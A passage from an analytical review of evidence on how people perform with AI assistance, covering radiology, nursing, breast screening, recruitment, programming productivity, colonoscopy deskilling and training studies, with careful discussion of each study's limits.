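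General distrust of the AI does not seem to explain the low weight either. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the participants called the AI inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's percentages meant.

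These are averages over people who differed a good deal. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. In follow-up analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

### How much depends on the five specialists

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and hospitals mainly give follow-up tests to patients whom a doctor already suspects of being ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists from Mount Sinai to read every X-ray along with the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists assigned to it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the five specialists, so if they tend to make the same mistake and the AI doesn't,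 the AI's correct answers are scored as errors.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other standards. The table shows the effect of the AI on radiologists who did not see the history, and the effect of the history on those who did not see the AI's predictions.

| Standard for the correct answer | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Change in error from the AI | Change in error from the history |
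|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average above 50% (main standard) | 78% | +1% | −4% |
| Specialists' average above 30% | 78% | 0% | −4% |
| Only cases where the specialists' verdict was clear | 61% | +5% | −3% |
| Specialists' average probability, with no cut-off | not applicable | −3% | −4% |
| Other participants who had seen the history | 43% | +4% | −7% |
| Other participants who had seen only the X-ray | 48% | +9% | +1% |

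The 9% increase is the only effect of the AI that is clearly too large to be chance. It probably makes the AI look worse than it is, because the standard was made from the judgments of unaided radiologists. A participant who moves towards the AI's prediction therefore moves away from the standard, even if the prediction is right. Still, none of the six rows shows an improvement of more than 3%, so the AI brought little or no average gain whichever standard is used.

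Two other findings depend more on who sets the standard. The AI beats most radiologists when specialists set it, but slightly fewer than half when the participants do. The history reduced error only when the people who set the standard had also seen it. People with more information are probably closer to the truth, so the history may well be useful, but part of the 4% reduction could arise because people who have read the same notes tend to agree.

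The measure of error also penalises honest uncertainty, so it may exaggerate the harm done by uncertain predictions. The specialists found each condition in only about 15% of patients, so someone who answered 0% every time would have had an average error of about 0.15. That is much lower than the radiologists' 0.23, though such a reader would be useless to a hospital. Measuring error against the specialists' average probability largely avoids this problem. By that measure, the AI reduced error slightly, but the pattern of help and harm across its predictions was similar.

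The paper's latest revision is from August 2026, but CheXpert dates from 2019. Amin and colleagues' formulas imply that a more accurate system would probably have helped the radiologists more, even if they had kept double counting.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, many participants in the experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods seem to have given it far too much. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good ratings would be high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the rest.

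All participants saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage risk of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants performed 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions than without help, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones.

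The percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other cases when they worked alone. "120% worse" therefore does not mean that they made more than twice as many mistakes. Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. "100% worse" would mean that the prediction shifted their concern by 4 points in the wrong direction, so they would give an emergency patient a 3, the usual rating for someone who is not in danger.

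The annotations did little to protect participants from misleading predictions. Ohio State University reports that a wrong prediction swayed participants even when the highlighted data did not support it. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

How much this matters in a hospital depends on how often the AI's predictions are misleading. The ten cases don't show this, because the researchers chose them to see how people cope with good, mediocre and poor predictions, not to reproduce an ordinary night shift. As a rough guide, if every prediction either improved judgment by about 60%, like the best in the experiment, or reduced it by about 108%, like the worst, the average effect would be harmful only when more than 36% of predictions were misleading. If a point of harm on a misjudged patient mattered ten times as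 much as a point of improvement elsewhere, that threshold would fall to about 5%.

Few hospitals would keep a warning system that badly misled its users a third of the time, but many might accept one that did so in one case out of twenty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such tools make nurses perform worse on average, and stronger evidence that a hospital could overlook serious harm if it checked only average performance.

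A hospital trial can measure the net effect, because staff see good and bad predictions in their usual proportions. CONCERN is an early-warning system that draws on nurses' observations of their patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, compared with usual care. Patients were also about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings. These findings are compatible with the Ohio State result, since the two systems differ and the trial's averages could include some patients harmed by wrong predictions.

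The contrast between the nurses and the radiologists has several possible explanations. Most of the nursing participants were students, while the radiologists read scans for a living. The red bar may have been unusually persuasive. Morey and colleagues also tested how people respond when the AI is badly wrong, which should produce larger shifts than an ordinary mix of cases. Both groups had difficulty telling when the AI was worth following.

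### What happens across many experiments

Either experiment could be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) drew its 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

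On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two partners alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.23. That would be 2.3 points on a test where scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. The result depended strongly on the task and on which partner was better alone.

| | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
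| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is probably not due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes both a part that needs human insight and routine filling-in that AI can do well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

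The larger difference in results is between tasks where people alone outperform the AI and tasks where the AI alone outperforms people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same screens, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

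AI assistance raised people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews by 14 points, but accepting every AI answer would have raised it by another 4. In the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the difference between the tasks may have a simpler explanation. People who are right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake do barely better than chance, so they have little to add, and most of their reasons for overruling the AI will be bad.

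Whether the person or the AI was better at the task also explains why enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite the same experiments. When the AI was better, people gained more from its help than they did otherwise (g = 0.74 compared with working alone), but they also fell furthest short of the AI's own performance.

The pooled result may somewhat understate the benefits of collaboration. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, so luck partly determines the choice and slightly inflates that partner's score. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where working together might matter most. However, small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer positive results, so the true gain may be smaller than the pooled estimate of 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this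 bias in the shortfall against the better partner.

The results also varied widely between experiments, and chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of that variation. Most of the rest is unexplained, so the average is a poor prediction of the result at any particular hospital or firm. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall.

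That last finding may reflect the design of the experiments more than the value of explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined what participants in the same 74 papers had a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. They never found out which of their answers were right, so they could hardly learn when the AI tended to be wrong. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants received this feedback.

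Participants who received both explanations and feedback on their answers outperformed the better partner by 0.30, but this difference comes from only 24 results and could be due to chance. Those who received explanations without feedback fell short by 0.31. Berger and colleagues caution that no study varied the feedback at random, so the experiments that provided it may have differed in other ways.

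If they are right, the experiments mostly show how people use an AI when it is new to them. Performance might improve later in jobs where people soon learn the correct answer, as programmers do when they run their code. It might not improve much in radiology, where even the researchers had to use a panel of experts' judgment in place of a known correct answer.

### Whether newer AI changes the pattern

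The pattern held in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The estimated shortfall was larger, at 0.35, but the margins of error overlap so much that the true shortfall may be no larger. The estimate comes from 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 when eight outliers are excluded.

Relative ability mattered again, with people gaining much more over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner. This happened mainly in decision tasks, where the AI clearly outperformed people, whereas the two were about equally good at creative tasks. Participants recruited from online marketplaces for small paid tasks gained less than others. Experiments that rely largely on such workers may therefore underestimate what professionals would gain, although the nursing and radiology results suggest that expertise does not reliably prevent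 mistakes.

This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older systems did. The result could also be a coincidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. The features also tend to occur together, so experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways that helped.

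The gain over people alone is harder to interpret than in the radiology experiment because Vaccaro and colleagues put speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale. A person who writes an equally good report in half the time therefore counts as having improved. The figures also depend on how well the AI agents read the papers. A different company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but that result is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

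An experiment with doctors shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which 46 doctors used a chatbot and another 46 used only internet searches and medical references. They explained how they would handle five patient cases, which were graded using a marking scheme prepared by other physicians. The chatbot alone and the doctors who used it scored about the same, and both scored higher than the doctors without it. The scores gave no sign that the doctors had improved on what the chatbot could do alone.

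Evidence about the newest models is still limited. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed experiments, and the AI in such an experiment is often a year or more out of date by the time it is published. The split by stronger partner suggests that as AI gets better at a task, its users should gain more over working alone but fall further short of what the AI could do without them. Fewer doctors would then do worse with AI than they did before, but more would do worse than the AI alone.

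## Results from AI use at work

Most participants in the laboratory experiments used an AI for a single session, whereas people at work use one for months, on tasks that matter to them. But employers seldom assign AI tools at random. Employees who take up a tool early tend to differ from those who don't, and a firm that introduces one often changes other things in the same year. Researchers have run randomized trials in breast screening, recruitment and programming, but the evidence on company-wide output and lost skill comes from comparisons over time, which are easier to misread.

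### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or screening supported by an AI system called Transpara.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring examinations. If an examination was in the riskiest 1%, radiologists were supposed to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. At least one radiologist read every examination, so this was not full selective automation.

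In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the numbers of cancers found and readings done. Gommers and colleagues then reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
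| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. They were compared with two unaided specialists, a harder standard than the single reader in most experiments.

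The benefit to the women is less certain. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and some of those might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure of benefit, because finding harmless tumours does not prevent them. They were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the AI procedure does not increase the number of dangerous cancers missed by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, but it does not yet establish that the procedure misses fewer than the old one.

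Sorting the examinations saved work, but it can't directly explain the extra cancers found. Examinations that scored 10 got two readers, as in the standard procedure, and all the others got one instead of two. If the number of readers had been the only difference, radiologists should have found slightly fewer cancers in the AI group. The gain must have come from how the radiologists responded to the scores, the marks and the instruction to call back the riskiest 1%.

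Sorting may still have helped indirectly. Roughly one screening in 200 finds cancer, and people tend to overlook rare things when they search for them. A radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 10 has a reason to expect cancer and may look harder. The researchers tested the whole procedure at once, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. The trial also had no AI-only group, so it shows an augmentation gain but can't show complementarity.

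The form of the advice probably helps explain why these radiologists gained from AI when those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not. CheXpert gave a percentage, which radiologists had to weigh against their own impression of the same image. A mark on a mammogram shows radiologists where to look again. It adds little if they had already considered that spot, but it lets them judge for themselves a spot they had overlooked. Transpara is also newer and was built for a single disease. MASAI covered one AI product in one region with experienced radiologists, so the result may not carry over to a programme that is short of specialists.

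### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's recruitment trial is the best-known evidence that a more accurate AI can make people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual rates, and gave each 44 applications for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy.

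He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI how often their system was right. The recruiters first practiced on 12 applications, with feedback on each answer. The results come from the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figures for the AI groups are the averages for recruiters without AI plus his estimated effects.

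| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Decisions that matched the AI's | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters using the 75% accurate system spent about 50% more time on each application than those using the 85% accurate system, and their assessments were slightly more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led recruiters to "fall asleep at the wheel".

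The evidence for that is weaker than the phrase suggests. A one-point difference in accuracy would arise by chance about half the time. The gap is more convincing on a 10-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but even there it is only borderline statistically significant. The difference in time is well supported, but recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The unusual group was the recruiters with the worse AI, who worked harder than anyone else, perhaps because they had read that it would be wrong a quarter of the time.

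Recruiters with the 85% system also lost accuracy by overruling it. They scored 74%, but would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They disagreed with the AI on about a quarter of the applications. Each decision was a yes or a no, so one side was right in each disagreement, and the gap in accuracy implies that the AI was right in roughly 70% of them. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its advice.

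Later accounts have exaggerated this result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's data, the recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better, although that gain could also be due to chance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* wrongly calls the advantage of the worse AI "clear and striking".

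The results by experience fit Dell'Acqua's account better. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained three points from the worse AI and one from the better one. The less experienced gained almost nothing from the worse AI and two or three points from the better one. He suggests that experts have more to contribute when something prompts them to think. This is only a reasonable guess, because each group had around 40 recruiters before he divided them by experience. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it can't show whether the recruiters with the worse AI would have kept up their extra effort for a week.

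### How long programmers take with AI

The recruiters did no worse with AI than without it, but a group of professional programmers did worse. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that they already planned to do. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI.

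The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers outside the study predicted even larger savings, of nearly 40%.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, with or without AI, but they misjudged what the AI contributed.

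Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew well.

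Nobody had to use the AI, so the slowdown must come partly from programmers' poor choices about when to use it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the five most likely causes. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why the time seemed shorter. If so, they may have gained something they valued even though they lost time, but the researchers found no clear evidence either way.

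The trial's limits include its small sample of sixteen programmers, who knew when they had AI and reported their own times. The main estimate corrects for the AI tasks having been slightly harder. Without that correction, the slowdown would be 34%. The researchers still found a slowdown when they measured and analysed the times in other ways, but they warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

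The result also reflects tools from early 2025, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

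METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore left out the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse.

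In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April, 349 technical workers said that AI made them about three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable in their work, depending on how METR asked. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart, so the reported speedup may include time they would never have spent. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

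Other randomized trials found gains even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies, covering 4,867 programmers, some of whom got an assistant that suggests code as they type. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The sample was far larger than METR's and came from ordinary corporate work. However, the number of completed tasks is a weak measure, because a programmer can raise it by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before it assigned the AI.

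The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about how AI affects programmers today. The gap between the programmers' believed and measured speed remains better evidence, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own work, and no later measurement has shown that this ability has improved. So a manager who asks employees whether AI helps them will mostly find out whether they like it.

### What programmers produce over months

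*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software firm while its staff learned to use AI tools, which neither METR trial did. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

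The firm met its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into more pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

This was not a randomized trial, and the developers who adopted AI early were already more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier record, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate could be due to chance. These methods may underestimate the effect, because they attribute any company-wide growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. The evidence that AI raised output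 is fairly secure, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with months of use. It was 44% in code the firm had started since 2022, but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older code. Both patterns help reconcile this study with METR's first trial, in which programmers with little practice in Cursor worked on mature projects. Since the AI models also improved during the period, the researchers can't separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

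The amount of checking needed grows in proportion to the number of changes. At the firm, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by 50%. The firm made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
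| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The model of reduced effort predicts this pattern when errors become rarer. It could also arise because reviewers had twice as much to read, and they may have read carefully before approving without comment. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

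The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, as it would be expected to if reviewers were letting more bad code through. This is some evidence against an increase in sudden breakdowns, but with three times as many changes, a steady share still means more reversals in total. Counting reversals also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and code that is merely hard to maintain. The firm was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

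Data from other firms look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros did not assign the tools at random either, so part of these increases may come from teams that took on riskier projects. Still, the difference between firms is a reason not to treat one well-run firm as typical.

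A large increase in code may also lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended.

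| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Published versions ("releases") | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. If writing code takes 40% of the time a product needs and AI reduces this to nothing, the other 60% remains, so the team can finish at most two-thirds more products. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, where zero means that extra code can't make up for missing human work at all and anything above one means that it does so easily.

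The number of new apps rose sharply on two of the four app stores studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

This study is also observational, so developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although the researchers found only very small effects when they repeated the analysis for two tools that do not use AI. They measured effects only on public projects, and the estimate for releases uses only the minority of developers who had recently published something. Releases can also contain more improvements than they used to, in which case counting them understates the gain.

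Neither of the 2026 studies suggests that AI made programmers less productive. But in both, their work shifted towards checking, which a firm that counted only code would have missed. Bastani and Cachon's incentive model implies that checking also becomes harder to motivate as the AI improves.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Programmers who rely on AI may also lose the ability to work without it. The most direct evidence of such a loss at work comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) examined how well doctors who were used to such a system performed without it.

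Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021. From then on, whether it was used in an examination depended on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, did the examinations in both periods. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This is a drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

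This study measured the same people before they had AI, which the simulator studies of pilots did not do. But it had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so any other change that winter could be responsible for the result.

Patients in the second period were about three years younger, which should lower the adenoma detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records of more than a third of them.

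The doctors were also busier. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI was introduced. A doctor with that many more patients may search each one less thoroughly, with or without AI.

The results with the AI switched on strengthen this suspicion. On days when doctors used it, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, more than on days without it but less than before the clinics had it. Randomized trials elsewhere suggest that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. If lost skill were the whole explanation, it would have had to cancel that entire benefit within three months. A change in the patients or the workload would lower detection rates both with and without the AI.

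Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark growths, and so scanned the rest of the picture less actively. Such a lapse of attention should disappear soon after a clinic removes the AI, but the researchers could not check this because the study ended while the clinics were still using it.

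It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. Per examination, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and these are the most likely to become cancer. They may have missed mainly small growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline in detection.

If the effect is real, many trials may also exaggerate how much the AI helps. In these trials, the same doctors examine some patients with the AI and others without it, and using it could make them worse when they work without it. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning whole clinics to use the AI or not. They could then switch it off for a few weeks to see whether the doctors return to their old rate.

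## Whether training people helps

Training people to work with AI can mean at least three things. They can learn how a tool works and where it tends to fail. They can learn to weigh its output, judging in each case how far it should change their minds. Or they can acquire or maintain the ability to do the work without it. A radiologist may know how accurate an AI is and still misjudge how much its percentage should change their reading of a particular X-ray. Another may weigh the percentages well while slowly losing the ability to read X-rays without the AI.

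To find out whether a course works, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Most studies of trained users gave everyone the same course and varied something else, usually the AI or its advice, so they show how trained people behave but rarely how much the training changed their behavior.

### Knowing how the tool works

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists received written instructions and a video explaining how CheXpert's developers had built the AI, how accurate it was for various conditions, and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They then saw fifty example patients, each with an X-ray and the AI's output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start reading cases. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

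The radiologists still gave the predictions too little weight and counted the image twice. Confusion does not seem to be the reason, because only two of the 104 participants who commented on the tool afterwards seemed confused by it. Everyone received the instruction, so we can't tell whether the radiologists would have done even worse without it, but it did not prevent these errors.

The instruction did include the fact the radiologists most needed, that the AI saw only the X-ray. But to decide how much to discount the AI's opinion, a radiologist has to know more than that it overlaps with their own. They also have to know what the AI usually predicts for similar X-rays and how often it is right about them. Radiologists cannot learn when the AI is wrong from examples that show only an X-ray and a prediction. Even with the correct diagnoses added, fifty examples would be few. If a condition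 affects about 15% of patients, as in the experiment, only seven or eight of the fifty would have it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting, meaning how to phrase requests to the model. The overview consisted of videos and documents showing effective ways to use the tool.

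About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks, which GPT-4 could do well, to develop an idea for a new shoe. The others advised an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this second task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet the consultants received looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted everything in.

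| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The AI made consultants worse at the brand task, and the overview probably made them worse still. Consultants who had seen the overview did almost 11 percentage points worse than those who had only the AI, with a margin of error from about 1 point better to 22 points worse. A gap that large would appear by chance a little less than one time in ten if the overview had no effect. They also finished nearly five minutes sooner, and that difference is more certain.

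On the shoe tasks, the prompting overview raised quality slightly, and probably not by chance. Instruction in prompting may therefore have helped consultants get more from the AI on tasks it did well, but it may also have made them quicker to accept the AI's wrong answers. A supervisor could easily have missed these mistakes. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

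The consultants had reason to try hard, since their results could affect their bonuses. But the evidence that training did harm comes from a single task, built around the weaknesses of a model that is now very old. The consultants were taught to use the tool effectively, and teaching them to check its answers might have helped instead.

### Physicians with longer courses

The consultants' overview was brief, so a longer course might do better. Researchers in Pakistan have run several trials with physicians who had taken one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes the first, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Some physicians used GPT-4o with their usual references, and others used the references alone. All of them were to have at least ten hours of training in using the chatbot, writing prompts and evaluating the answers,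 according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025).

The published version of the study includes 58 physicians. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it averaged 43%, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences, where the lead researcher works.

The Pakistani trial does not show whether the course helped, because both groups took it. The 28-point gap between them measures the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from a chatbot among 50 physicians who had taken no such course. They scored 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, and the margin of error on the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The course may not explain why the two trials differed, because the physicians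 in the earlier trial used an older model and already did well unaided, which left less room for improvement.

A second trial, in the summer of 2025, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took part. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half could see error-free suggestions, while the other half could see suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes.

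According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians averaged 84.9% when all the suggestions were sound and 73.3% when three of the six contained errors. The reported difference is 14 percentage points rather than 11.6, probably because the researchers adjusted for other factors. The accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis differed more, by about 18 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot.

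The trial does not support AI-Rx's description of this as a loss caused by exposure to AI, or its conclusion that education is not the problem. Both groups had AI and had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how the same physicians would have done without AI, or how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

The comparison is also a doubtful measure of automation bias, though the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, presents it as a precise one. A physician who spotted an error and ignored it still had to solve the case unaided, while a physician in the other group had correct advice on the same case. In the first trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 28 points. Losing that help on half of the cases would lower scores by 14 points, as much as the reported gap, even if the errors misled nobody. This estimate is rough because the cases differed between the trials. Some physicians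 probably were misled, and a third group working without AI would have shown how many.

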